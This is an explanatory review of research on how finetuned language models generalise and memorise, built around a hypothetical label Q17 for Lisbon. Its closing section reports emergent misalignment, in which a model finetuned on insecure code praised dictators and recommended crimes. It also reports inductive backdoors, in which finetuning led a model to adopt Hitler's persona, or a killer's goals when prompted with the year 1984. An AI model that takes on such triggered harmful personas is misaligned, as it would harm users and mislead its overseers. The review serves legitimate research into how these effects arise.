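Here *r* is the rank (the number of columns in *B*) and α is a scaling constant. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the added part is a sum of terms of the form *b*<sub>i</sub>(*a*<sub>i</sub> · *x*). Each column *b*<sub>i</sub> of *B* is a direction, and the matching row *a*<sub>i</sub> of *A* determines how strongly the input activates it. LoRA can therefore change the activations differently depending on whether the prompt mentions Q17. A steering vector *v* is a simpler change that turns *h* into *h* + *v*, with the same *v* for every input.

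Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that LoRA often learns something close to the simpler change. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B on the city and function tasks from *Connecting the Dots*, and on a task by Betley and colleagues in which a model is trained to always take the risky option, or always the safe one, and is then asked to describe its attitude to risk. LoRA on one well-chosen layer worked at least as well as LoRA on all of them. On the city and function tasks, models with LoRA on every layer almost completely failed the out-of-context questions, probably because they overfitted.

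To see what the single layer had learned, Wang and colleagues recorded the vector that LoRA added at each of 20 tokens from a training example and 20 tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Nearly every pair scored close to 1 or −1. The method did not force this result, since a rank of 64 allows the vectors to point in many directions.

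To test whether the shared direction was enough to produce the behaviour, they also took it from the trained LoRA layer and added it, at a fixed strength, to the original model. On the function task, the model could then answer out-of-context questions, though less reliably than with LoRA. Steering vectors trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on the city, function and risk tasks. The vector for safe choices was partly readable, since the output words closest to it included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. The vectors taken from LoRA on the other tasks had no clear meaning.

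In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to models that write insecure code and models that try to make a user say a particular word. Rank-1 LoRA on one layer, which can add only one direction, was enough for the insecure-code model to describe itself correctly in 85% of its answers. A steering vector trained directly gave 87%. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and a vector trained on one task produced few correct self-descriptions on the other. The models had apparently learned a separate direction for each behaviour rather than a general direction for describing themselves.

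A vector that does not depend on the name should also affect prompts that do not contain the name. This explains the generalisation for a general behaviour such as risk-taking, because the same vector shifts the model's choices and its self-description, so the model can describe itself as risky without a label in the prompt. For Q17, this effect would be a problem, because a constant push towards Lisbon would also affect questions about other cities or other labels. The models in *Connecting the Dots* gave different answers for five labels. A single constant vector could not have produced those answers, since it would favour the same city for every label.

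The experiments on cities and functions don't require a constant vector either. Wang and colleagues trained steering vectors for these tasks and added them only at the label's tokens. This is close to neologism learning, except that the trained vector is added in a later layer instead of at the input. In the Trafalgar passage, LoRA's additions kept the same direction when the label was absent, but they could have been much weaker, because the absolute value of cosine similarity ignores a vector's length and sign. Wang and colleagues describe LoRA as adding a vector "(conditionally)" along one direction.

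Park and colleagues compared a trained token with LoRA on the same responses, using Mistral 7B. With the token for short answers, the median and average replies were close to the intended length. The LoRA model's average reply was longer than the original model's because it sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit. They point out that a user can restore the model's ordinary behaviour by leaving out the token, but can't do this with the LoRA model. However, the LoRA training data had no token to mark when answers should be short, so nothing in the data taught it to limit the change to some prompts. They also did not search for the best LoRA settings.

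More than one vector can represent "Lisbon". Adding the difference between the activations for a city's real name and those for its label also works in early layers, but the trained vectors pointed in quite different directions. On the function task, training again with a different random seed gave a vector only slightly similar to the previous one. Different vectors can apparently lead the later layers to the same concept, so finding a vector that works does not show that finetuning uses that vector.

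### Stored facts and the parts that use them

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how a network uses one new fact to answer a question about another. After finetuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model can complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". Feng and colleagues propose that three groups of components work together to do this:

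- Upstream components process the prompt and pass on a representation of John Doe.
- Informative components turn this representation into Tokyo. The weight changes that matter for the answer are in these components.
- Downstream components turn Tokyo into Japanese, using what they learned in pretraining.

A component here is an MLP or attention head at a given layer and position in the text. To find the informative ones, Feng and colleagues ask what would happen if a single component had its finetuned weights while the rest of the model kept its original ones. If *R* is the original model's score for the correct answer, such as its log-probability, the informative score of component *C* is:

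*I*<sub>C</sub> = *R*[*W*<sub>C</sub> ← *W*′<sub>C</sub>] − *R*

A downstream component with its original weights should improve the answer when it receives the input that the earlier finetuned layers would give it. An upstream component should matter more to the answer once the later layers have their finetuned weights. Computing all these scores exactly would take too long, so Feng and colleagues used linear approximations.

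In OLMo-7B, an open model, the informative components for John Doe's city were mainly MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of his name. The downstream components were in the late layers, at the last token of the prompt. The pattern changed when the new fact came second in the chain. For example, a model might learn that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and then have to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The model already stores the temple's location, and answering requires the new fact in its late layers.

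Feng and colleagues checked this by freezing either the first 24 layers or the last 8 during finetuning. They ranked the correct answer among the possible answers by probability, with 0 as the best rank. The model learned the facts perfectly in both cases. For questions such as John Doe's language, the average rank was 9.25 without finetuning, 6.50 with the early layers frozen and 0.10 with the late layers frozen. The effect reversed for questions such as the mayor's name, where the rank was 0.50 with the early layers frozen and 6.60 with the late layers frozen. We therefore can't tell from a direct question about a fact whether the model has stored it where a further question needs it. If Q17 behaves like John Doe, a model that has the link to Lisbon only in its late layers could say which city Q17 is but fail to name the Tagus.

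The account must also explain why finetuning stores facts in a form that the rest of the network can use. Feng and colleagues suggest that the network learns to do this in pretraining, when the data contains a consequence of a fact it has already stored. The network can memorise the consequence separately or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If it learns to derive it, the same components can later process new facts of the same kind. The order of the training data should then matter, because a model trained on every consequence before the matching fact has no stored fact to derive it from.

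To test this prediction, they invented two relations, "dax" and "wug", and assigned a random animal to each city. If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo-7B on many such pairs in three orders: facts first, consequences first, and mixed together. The model learned all the training statements each time. They then taught each model "dax" facts about new people and tested it on the matching "wug" consequences. Models that had seen facts first or a mixture generalised much better than those that had seen consequences first. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models gave similar results.

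A second test moved the learned ability from one model to another. Feng and colleagues took the weight changes from the stage in which a model that already knew the facts learned their consequences, and added these changes to a model trained on different facts about the same people:

*W*<sub>graft</sub> = *W*<sub>F′</sub> + (*W*<sub>F,Impl F</sub> − *W*<sub>F</sub>)

Here *F* is the original set of facts and *F*′ is the altered set. Adding the weight changes improved the average rank of the correct consequences of the altered facts from 9.13 to 1.13. If the changes contained only memorised consequences, the model should have reproduced the old ones. In a control, adding changes from a model that had learned the consequences without the facts gave an average rank of 8.38. The grafted model also ranked the old consequences higher than before, at 3.30, so the changes held some memorised answers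 as well as the ability to derive new ones.

The experiments don't explain why generalisation often appeared only at certain learning rates, or why even models that had seen consequences first generalised a little, which suggests another mechanism. The account also doesn't predict that models will answer every two-step question correctly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* traces failures to a mismatch between the lower layers, which represent the intermediate step, and the upper layers, which have to reason from it. In that paper, further training the upper layers on single facts, presented as pairs of internal states, substantially improved answers to two-step questions that the model had previously failed. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the downstream components had been unable to use what they received.

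### Why training may fill in a missing fact

The experiments of Feng and colleagues show where a network stores facts and uses them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, ask why training leads a network to extend a pattern from one person to another at all. Suppose the training data state that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. They never mention Raul's language. If *x* is the model's score for "Raul speaks French", the scores form a small table:

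| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | *x* |

Many values of *x* fit the training data equally well. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to find a solution that is small by some measure. One such measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For this matrix it is √(3 + *x*²), which is smallest at *x* = 0, so a model that minimises it learns nothing about Raul's language.

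Another measure is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the square of the nuclear norm equals the squared Frobenius norm plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, so here the nuclear norm is √(3 + *x*² + 2|*x* − 1|). It falls from √5, or about 2.24, at *x* = 0 to its minimum of 2 at *x* = 1. At that point the two columns are identical and the matrix has rank 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero matrix. The model then treats Raul exactly like Alice and predicts that he speaks French.

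Which norm applies depends on how the network stores its weights. In an attention head, a value matrix *W*<sub>V</sub> extracts information from a token and an output matrix *W*<sub>O</sub> writes the result. In real transformers these matrices are trained separately, but theorists often replace them with a single matrix *W*<sub>OV</sub> = *W*<sub>O</sub>*W*<sub>V</sub><sup>T</sup>. The two versions can represent the same functions. Huang and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, training the single matrix favours a small Frobenius norm, while training the pair favours a small nuclear norm. This is because, among all pairs with the same product, the smallest possible value of half the sum of their squared Frobenius norms equals the nuclear norm of that product.

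Their theorem gives a lower bound on the margin, the amount by which the correct answer to an unseen question beats a wrong one. Suppose that, for each fact, *m*<sub>train</sub> people appear with both the fact and its consequence, and *m*<sub>test</sub> people appear with the fact alone. For the pair of matrices, the margin is at least the smaller of √(*m*<sub>train</sub>/*m*<sub>test</sub>) and 1. For the single matrix, the margin over other possible consequences is 0. With one Alice and one Raul, the bound is 1, which agrees with *x* = 1 in the table. If three people are in Raul's position, the nuclear norm of the larger table is smallest when each missing score is 1/√3, or about 0.58, which again matches the bound. (The table simplifies the theorem by fixing the known scores at exactly 1 and leaving out the wrong answers.)

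Huang and colleagues tested the theory on a network with one attention head, using 80 people and 20 facts. For each fact, one person appeared with the consequence and three without it. Both versions of the network learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices answered the unseen questions correctly.

The bound depends only on the numbers of people, so it applies whether or not the fact really implies the consequence. If the data state that Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, the same training should lead the model to conclude that Raul codes in Java. Huang and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using real pairs of cities and languages and four sets of invented or mismatched pairs. The training data included both facts for four people in each group, and the models had to infer the second fact for the rest.

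The models ranked the correct answer almost perfectly for real pairs, with average ranks between 0.00 and 0.13, where 0 is best. Average ranks for invented or mismatched pairs were worse and varied more, from 0.15 to 4.55. Each question had ten possible answers, five of the right type, so a model that could identify only the type would average 2. The models did better than 2 in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and invented or mismatched pairing. Qwen-2-7B did worse than 2 on two of its four pairings, and on one of those it did no better than chance.

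Huang and colleagues call the inferences from invented pairs hallucinations, which fits claims about the real world, where living in Paris doesn't determine anyone's programming language. Within the training data, however, the pairing held for everyone whose language the model had seen, so extending it to Raul is ordinary induction. The result shows that the models don't reliably separate coincidences in the finetuning data from real connections, even though they learn real ones more easily. The theorem covers a single layer of linear attention with fixed attention weights, and the evidence that it extends to large models comes from the experiments.

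### Where the accounts differ

Three of the accounts describe a small change that gives the rest of the network access to something it already contains. A trained embedding makes this change at the input, and a steering vector makes it at a later layer. If the vector acts only at the tokens of a name, it has the role that Feng and colleagues assign to informative components, and later layers use what it adds. The locations of these changes are also consistent. Wang and colleagues got their best results at layer 2 for one of the functions and layer 15 for Tokyo, both within the early and middle layers that OLMo-7B needed in order to use John Doe's city in a further step.

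The low-rank account does not require earlier knowledge. The small network of Huang and colleagues had no pretraining and learned every pairing from the same data that introduced the people. A correct answer about Raul's language may therefore come from Alice's example rather than pretraining. The answer to Q17 can't come from another example, because the finetuning data don't mention rivers. To show that a model is using earlier knowledge, an experimenter should leave the consequence out of the finetuning data for every label, not only the one in the test question.

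The order of the data matters only in Feng and colleagues' account. Huang and colleagues' theorem describes the result of training on all the data together and doesn't cover training in separate stages. Both accounts therefore predict success when facts and consequences are mixed. The poor results from training on consequences before facts don't contradict the theorem, but they are evidence for a process that it leaves out.

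The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for prompts without the new name. A trained embedding can't affect these prompts, because they don't use it. If finetuning instead adds a constant vector, the model's outputs on them should change as much as on prompts with the name. Informative components should respond mainly to the name whose fact they store. A developer could test this on Q17 by asking the model to name any European city, before and after finetuning, without mentioning the label. If it answers "Lisbon" much more often after finetuning, that would favour the constant vector.

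## Memorisation of the finetuning data and how to test for it

A model that has only memorised its finetuning data can still answer some questions about Q17. Researchers use "memorisation" for several things: repeating a text word for word, predicting a text better because it was in the training data, and looking up an answer stored under a name. A test for one of these kinds of memorisation can miss the others.

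### Three meanings of memorisation

In its narrowest sense, memorisation means that training text can be extracted verbatim. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, use a common definition of this. A suffix *s* that follows a prefix of *k* tokens in a training document is *k*-extractable if the model, given the prefix and always choosing the most probable next token, generates exactly *s*. They finetuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples at a time and tested suffixes of 20 tokens. The number of extractable suffixes rose steeply in the first few epochs (passes through the data), often well before the models performed best on held-out data, so stopping training at that best point doesn't prevent verbatim memorisation.

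A common phrase may be extractable even from a model that never trained on the document in question. To deal with this, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare models trained with and without a document *x*:

mem(*x*) = E<sub>*S* ∋ *x*</sub>[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*)] − E<sub>*S* ∌ *x*</sub>[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x*)]

Here *S* is a random subset of the data, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on it, and *M* is the model's accuracy in predicting each next token of *x*. The first average is over subsets that contain *x* and the second is over subsets that don't. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models were enough to score every document. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently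 Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this definition.

The highest scores went to unusual texts, such as tables and passages in capital letters. Some very difficult texts scored low because even the models trained on them could not predict them. Stock-market reports written from a template also scored low, because a model that missed one report had trained on others almost identical to it. A text can therefore be memorised and still score low. If a developer repeats "Q17 is about 3,900 km from Moscow" 300 times and leaves out one copy, the score will be close to zero however well the model has memorised the sentence, so the comparison has to leave out every copy.

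The third meaning is a lookup by name, in which the model stores particular answers under a name and returns them when the name appears. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *TRAP*, using medical case reports. They gave each patient an invented identifier, such as ZYRA-4927, and finetuned models to produce the diagnosis from the report. They then asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone, which a model could give only if it had stored the two together. A lookup returns only answers that were in the finetuning data, whereas a link from Q17 to Lisbon also gives the model access to facts that the data never mentioned.

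Another of their experiments shows when models memorise instead of learning a rule. The models were trained on invented files about job applicants and had to give each applicant's "portal number", which a hidden rule computed from six details in the file. The rule had five levels of difficulty, but the files were the same at every level. At the easiest level, the models learned the rule within a few epochs and had memorised almost nothing by the time their validation loss (the error on held-out examples) was lowest. At the harder levels, they never found the rule and could reduce their error only by linking each number to the applicant's name and ID. They memorised more at all these levels, and more still when training continued past the lowest validation loss. The models had at most about a billion parameters, so a larger model might find some of the harder rules.

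### What each kind predicts for Q17

Suppose the finetuning data include Q17's distance from Warsaw but not its distance from Istanbul. Lisbon is about 2,800 km from Warsaw, but the noise added to the data changed this figure to 2,900 km. The table shows the answers to expect from a model that relies on only one of three processes.

| Question about Q17 | Verbatim recall | Lookup under "Q17" | Link to Lisbon |
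|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from Warsaw, in the training wording | 2,900 km | 2,900 km | About 2,800 km |
| Distance from Warsaw, in new wording | A guess | 2,900 km | About 2,800 km |
| Distance from Istanbul | A guess | A guess | About 3,200 km |
| River | A guess | A guess | The Tagus |
| Usual name | A guess | A guess | Lisbon |

Testing a single distance would not be enough to detect memorisation, because even GPT-4's typical error in *Connecting the Dots* was larger than this 100 km difference. An experimenter would have to check whether the model's errors across many of the trained distances correlate with the noise.

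Asking for the distance from Istanbul is a weaker test than asking about the river, because a model could place Q17 at a point on a map and work out new distances from there without identifying the city. Answering the river question or giving the city's usual name also requires knowing which city it is, or at least what lies at that point.

Counterfactual memorisation measures how an answer would change after retraining, not the process that produced the answer. If the developer retrained without any copy of the Warsaw statement, a model that had relied on recall or lookup could no longer give the Warsaw distance, while a model that had located Q17 from thousands of other statements would give almost the same answer. The definition doesn't cover the other questions, because their answers are not training examples. Zhang and colleagues extend it to counterfactual influence, the effect of one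 training example on the model's predictions for a different text. For the river question, the influence of any single distance should be close to zero, even though the model needs the distances as a group to answer.

### Tests and what they rule out

Five tests help to tell these processes apart:

- Held-out questions ask for something that no training example states, such as the river. A correct answer rules out both verbatim recall and a lookup, provided that the model could not have guessed it.
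- Paraphrased prompts ask for a trained fact in new words. A correct answer rules out recall that depends on the exact wording, but it is compatible with a lookup.
- For permuted labels, the experimenter shuffles the labels among the distance statements, so that no city fits the distances given for Q17, and trains a second model. If this model reproduces its training distances as well as the first one did, accuracy on those distances is no evidence that the first model located the city.
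- Fictitious facts with no overlap with earlier text rule out the possibility that the model could already answer before finetuning.
- An untrained control name is a label of the same form, such as Q18, that the finetuning data never use. If the model also puts Q18 on the Tagus, finetuning has made the answer more likely for any label.

The hidden rules of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues are close to permuted labels, because the answers are effectively random to a model that can't learn the rule. The test is needed because their models reduced their training error whether or not they could learn the rule.

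Paraphrased prompts become less informative when the training data also contain paraphrases, because a model may still score well on new wordings by recalling memorised training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues pretrained models on ordinary web text with biographies, book passages and test questions inserted, each a randomly chosen number of times between 0 and 256. Models trained on paraphrased biographies could recall the personal details across different wordings. Developers often add paraphrases because finetuned models learn poorly without them, as Berglund and colleagues found with their chatbots.

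Held-out questions detect memorisation best when some closely resemble training examples but have different answers. In *Hubble*, models trained on questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, did worse on slightly altered versions of those questions than on unrelated new ones. Presumably the altered questions triggered the memorised answers. When the test format differed from the training format, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of copies of a question in the training data rose. Testing only on unrelated new questions would not have revealed this.

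Fictitious facts cannot show whether the model connects a new label to old knowledge. If Q17 stood for an invented city, no earlier text would contain the name of its river. To test for this connection, the experimenter needs to give a real city a fictitious label. The control name then matters more, because the model already associates cities with rivers.

### The same facts in the prompt and in finetuning

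A model may fail a held-out question only because the question is too hard for it. To check for this, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, either finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a dataset or put the same dataset in its prompt. If the model can draw a conclusion from the prompt but not after finetuning, the conclusion is within its ability.

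One dataset, from the original work on the reversal curse, describes fictional celebrities. With the descriptions in its prompt, the model almost always chose the right name for a description, even when the data gave the name first. After finetuning, its accuracy was close to zero. It had scored at about chance before finetuning, so it hadn't already learned the answers, and finetuning made it worse. The finetuned model always chose names it had learned to produce at the end of a training example, whatever the description said. A score below chance is good evidence of memorisation, since a model that had learned nothing would score at chance.

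Lampinen and colleagues also built a larger dataset from 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, by replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. If "gruds" stands for dogs and "abmes" for mammals, the data might include the statements that gruds are abmes and that abmes are "rony" (warm-blooded). The model had to judge whether gruds are rony. The wrong options came from true statements about other categories, so a model could not succeed just by picking a word that had appeared in the data.

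On these questions the prompt still gave better results than finetuning, but the gap was smaller, and finetuning produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the rest of the data helped. If the training data include the statement that birds include eagles and, elsewhere, the statement that eagles have wings, a model can associate eagles with birds by a second route. It can then choose the right answer without having reversed the original statement, and a correct answer doesn't show which of the two happened. The hardest questions concerned categories for which the data gave only the parent category. Here the prompt helped very little, so the finetuned model's failure is weaker evidence about memorisation.

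These results seem to conflict with *Connecting the Dots*, where finetuned models did better than models with the examples in their prompt. The difference may arise because locating a city means combining many imprecise numbers, whereas reversing a statement or joining two of them requires only a few sentences. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, and with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than finetuning on some questions, including syllogisms.

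A model wrote out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions from the data, and adding these texts to the finetuning set largely closed the gap. The finetuned model then often did better than the model with the facts in its prompt. But some of the test answers may have been in the training data, since the added texts state conclusions that the original data only implied. An experimenter who uses this method has to check the held-out questions against the added texts as well as the original ones.

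### Rote learning as a first step

Rote learning can make later generalisation easier. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* by training models in two phases. In the first, the models trained repeatedly on pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". Each of five relations had its own token and 100 pairs. In the second phase, the models trained on some of the same pairs with an ordinary question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

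After the first phase, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, gave a high probability to "Cody Ross" after "Gene Finley [X]" but almost none after "Gene Finley" alone, so it could retrieve the stored fact only with the token [X]. One epoch of the second phase raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.18 to 0.79 for pairs that this phase had left out, and from 0 to 0.17 for other wordings of the question. Prompts about unrelated relations did not improve, so the model had not simply learned to say "Cody Ross" whenever it saw "Gene Finley". It could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the second phase was entirely in English.

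Wu and colleagues found that more memorisation led to better generalisation when they varied how long models spent learning 100 facts about authors before the second phase. After three epochs of rote learning and the second phase, the model answered 35% of questions in new wordings correctly. This rose to 89% with six epochs of rote learning and 98% with 20. With 20 epochs, the model answered 76% correctly even when the second phase used only one fact and one question. Models that had memorised the pairs without the token could not generalise in this way.

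The second phase taught the model that [X] means "mother", and the model could then generalise this relation to every pair it had stored. It still had to recall the name of Angela Becker's mother from memory, because nothing else in the data could have supplied it. The "unseen" facts were unseen only in the second phase. For Q17, the equivalent would be learning a new way to ask for distances that the model already stored, which would not help it find the river.

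The method helped less with questions that required more than rewording. Wu and colleagues trained the model on reversed questions for some of the pairs, and it then correctly answered 26% of reversed questions about the others. On questions that joined two facts, 15 epochs of rote learning made no difference, but 20 epochs raised accuracy from 14% to 36%. With the facts in the prompt, the model scored 100% on reversed questions and 95% on questions that joined two facts.

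### Traces of the training data in the activations

Finetuning also leaves traces other than copied examples and answers stored under names. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after finetuning on a narrow topic. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They inserted this average difference into an unrelated prompt and recorded which words the model predicted. They also added it to the finetuned model's activations while the model wrote.

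The differences revealed the topic of the finetuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false advice about baking cakes, the predicted words included "culinary", and the steered model wrote about baking methods. Another model had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers, with no mention of cats, and its predicted words still included "cat" and "kitty".

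Minder and colleagues gave such results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. With these results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general topic for 91% of the models. Without the results, it identified the topic for 39%, even with 50 questions.

They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by making cakes more likely everywhere. To test this, they removed the trace from the finetuned model's activations:

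*h̃* = *Ph*<sub>base</sub> + (*I* − *P*)*h*<sub>ft</sub>

Here *h*<sub>base</sub> and *h*<sub>ft</sub> are the activations before and after finetuning, and *P* picks out the part that lies along the average difference between them. The new activation *h̃* takes that part from the original model and the rest from the finetuned one. This replacement made predictions of the finetuning data worse in all three models. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also improved predictions of ordinary text, as expected if the finetuned models had overfit. But in Gemma3 1B it made predictions of ordinary text worse, possibly because finetuning had changed the model so much that it depended on the altered direction.

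Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the finetuning data removed most of the trace. One ordinary text for every ten finetuning texts reduced it considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. But the models also learned the intended false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. For Q17, such a trace would probably favour cities and distances in general, or Lisbon if all the examples were about one label. A constant steering vector has the same kind of effect, and a control name such as Q18 would help reveal it.

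Activations also carry information about when a model learned a name. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases and finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions about them in six successive stages. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations to tell first-stage aliases from last-stage ones. The probe was over 90% accurate on aliases held out from its training. Its accuracy fell to about 50% (chance) when they shuffled the probe's labels, used a model without finetuning, or mixed all the stages together from the start.

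This signal mostly reflected when the model had learned the name, rather than when it had been trained on a particular question. In another experiment, each person appeared in both of two stages but with different questions, such as the date of birth in one and the occupation in the other. A probe identified which stage had contained a given question with only about 60% accuracy, and after further training on the mixed data it did no better than chance. A probe still distinguished early names from late ones with about 63% accuracy after 30 epochs of mixed training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the model's confidence explained only a small part of the signal, and that the size of its activations did not explain it either.

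### Why there is no single yes-or-no answer

A model may recall one fact about Q17 and infer another, so asking whether it memorised or generalised makes sense only for a particular answer. Even one answer can involve both. For example, the models of Wu and colleagues correctly interpreted a new question and answered it with a memorised name.

Whether a test detects memorisation can also depend on what it measures. Wei and colleagues found that a passage inserted a few times into the training data could become measurably more probable even when the model could not reproduce it exactly. A test based on probability would detect this memorisation, but a test based on extraction would not.

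There is a further choice to make, which is what to compare the model with. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that most measures of memorisation ask whether a model gives a text more probability than some reference would. They split the finetuning data into halves, train one model on each, and average the difference over the *T* tokens of a text from the first model's half:

(1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub><*t*</sub>) − log *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub><*t*</sub>)]

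Here *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability from the first model and *p*<sub>ref</sub> the probability from the second. Anything that models learn from both halves cancels out. This needs two models instead of hundreds, but the result depends on how the experimenter divides the data.

Suppose the experimenter divides the statements about Q17 at random, so that each half contains thousands of distances. The models trained on the two halves can both locate the city and predict its distance from Warsaw about equally well, so the difference between them is small. If all the statements about Q17 go into one half instead, the model trained on the other half never encounters the label. The difference is then large for every distance, even if the model that saw the statements worked out that Q17 is Lisbon and memorised none of the figures. The random split measures what a model learned from individual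 statements, while the other split measures everything it learned about the name.

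## Evidence that the concept was learned in pretraining

Tests for memorisation can show that a model's answer about Q17's river goes beyond its finetuning examples, but not where the rest of the answer came from. Researchers usually infer that the model must already have known a fact if the finetuning data could not have supplied it. Some recent experiments give more direct evidence by prompting a model without changing its weights, or by repeating the same finetuning on copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining.

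### The argument by exclusion

For Q17, the argument runs as follows:

1. To answer "the Tagus", the model needs the fact that Lisbon stands on the Tagus.
2. The finetuning data neither state nor imply this fact.
3. The model's only other source of facts is its earlier training.
4. The model therefore learned the fact in earlier training.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but all three premises need checking.

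A model can answer correctly without having learned that Lisbon stands on the Tagus. The Tagus is the longest river in the Iberian peninsula, so a model that had only placed Q17 somewhere in Spain or Portugal might name it as the best guess. That guess would still depend on pretraining, but on how often the texts mention the Tagus rather than on any information about Lisbon. Madrid would be a better test city because it is just as famous but stands on the Manzanares, a small river that few people would guess from the region alone.

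Judging what the data imply is harder than judging what they state, because many examples together can imply something that no single example does. Suppose the data give the distances from five hidden cities to each of 500 known ones. There are 2,500 such distances, but a map of all 505 cities needs only 1,010 numbers, two coordinates per city. In principle, a system that had never encountered the names Moscow and Cairo could use the distances alone to reconstruct the map, up to rotation and reflection, and then measure distances that were not in the data. A correct answer about a new distance is therefore weak evidence of earlier knowledge. Asking for the name of a hidden city's river is a safer test, because the distances do not contain river names.

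The third premise treats everything before finetuning as one source. Elimination rules out the finetuning data, but it doesn't show which earlier stage or document the fact came from. Pretraining is the most likely source of a fact about a famous city because it uses by far the most text, but the deduction doesn't establish this.

### Answers that go beyond the finetuning data

The best-known case of broad generalisation from narrow finetuning is emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators or recommending crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of these answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. The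 effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

The code examples contain no dictators, so the model must have learned about dictators earlier. But the argument by exclusion is weak for the misalignment itself, because that is a tendency, not a fact. One could argue that thousands of harmful answers together imply "give harmful answers", and that the model needed earlier training only for the details. The contrast with the security-course version of the data is also less reliable than it first appeared. In Nadaf's own runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version.

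Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), provide cases that better support the argument because the answers contain checkable facts. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it answered requests to name a bird with nineteenth-century names that are no longer used. The model then often answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in that century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said the US had 38 states, which was correct from 1876 to 1889 but cannot be inferred from the bird names.

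Another experiment trained the model on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each answer is harmless and fits many other people, but together they identify him. The finetuned model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned. As with the distances to Q17, the model had to combine the examples to work out who they described. Everything it said about him beyond those 90 facts must have come from earlier training.

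Two further experiments are even harder to explain by the finetuning data. One used random strings of digits with a number hidden in a fixed position. When the number was 16, the model had to act like the sixteenth US president, Abraham Lincoln. In some training runs, the model learned to respond correctly to the numbers of presidents who did not appear in the finetuning data, which requires knowing the order of the presidents. Other runs, which differed only in their random seed, failed. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data, with no matching change in training loss.

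The other experiment used the Terminator, a film character. The same actor plays him as a killer in the first film, which is set in 1984, and as a protector in the later films. Betley and colleagues finetuned a model only on the protector's benevolent goals. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted the killer's goals. A model that only extended its finetuning examples would have stayed benevolent, so this one must have learned the connection between 1984 and the killer from text it saw before finetuning.

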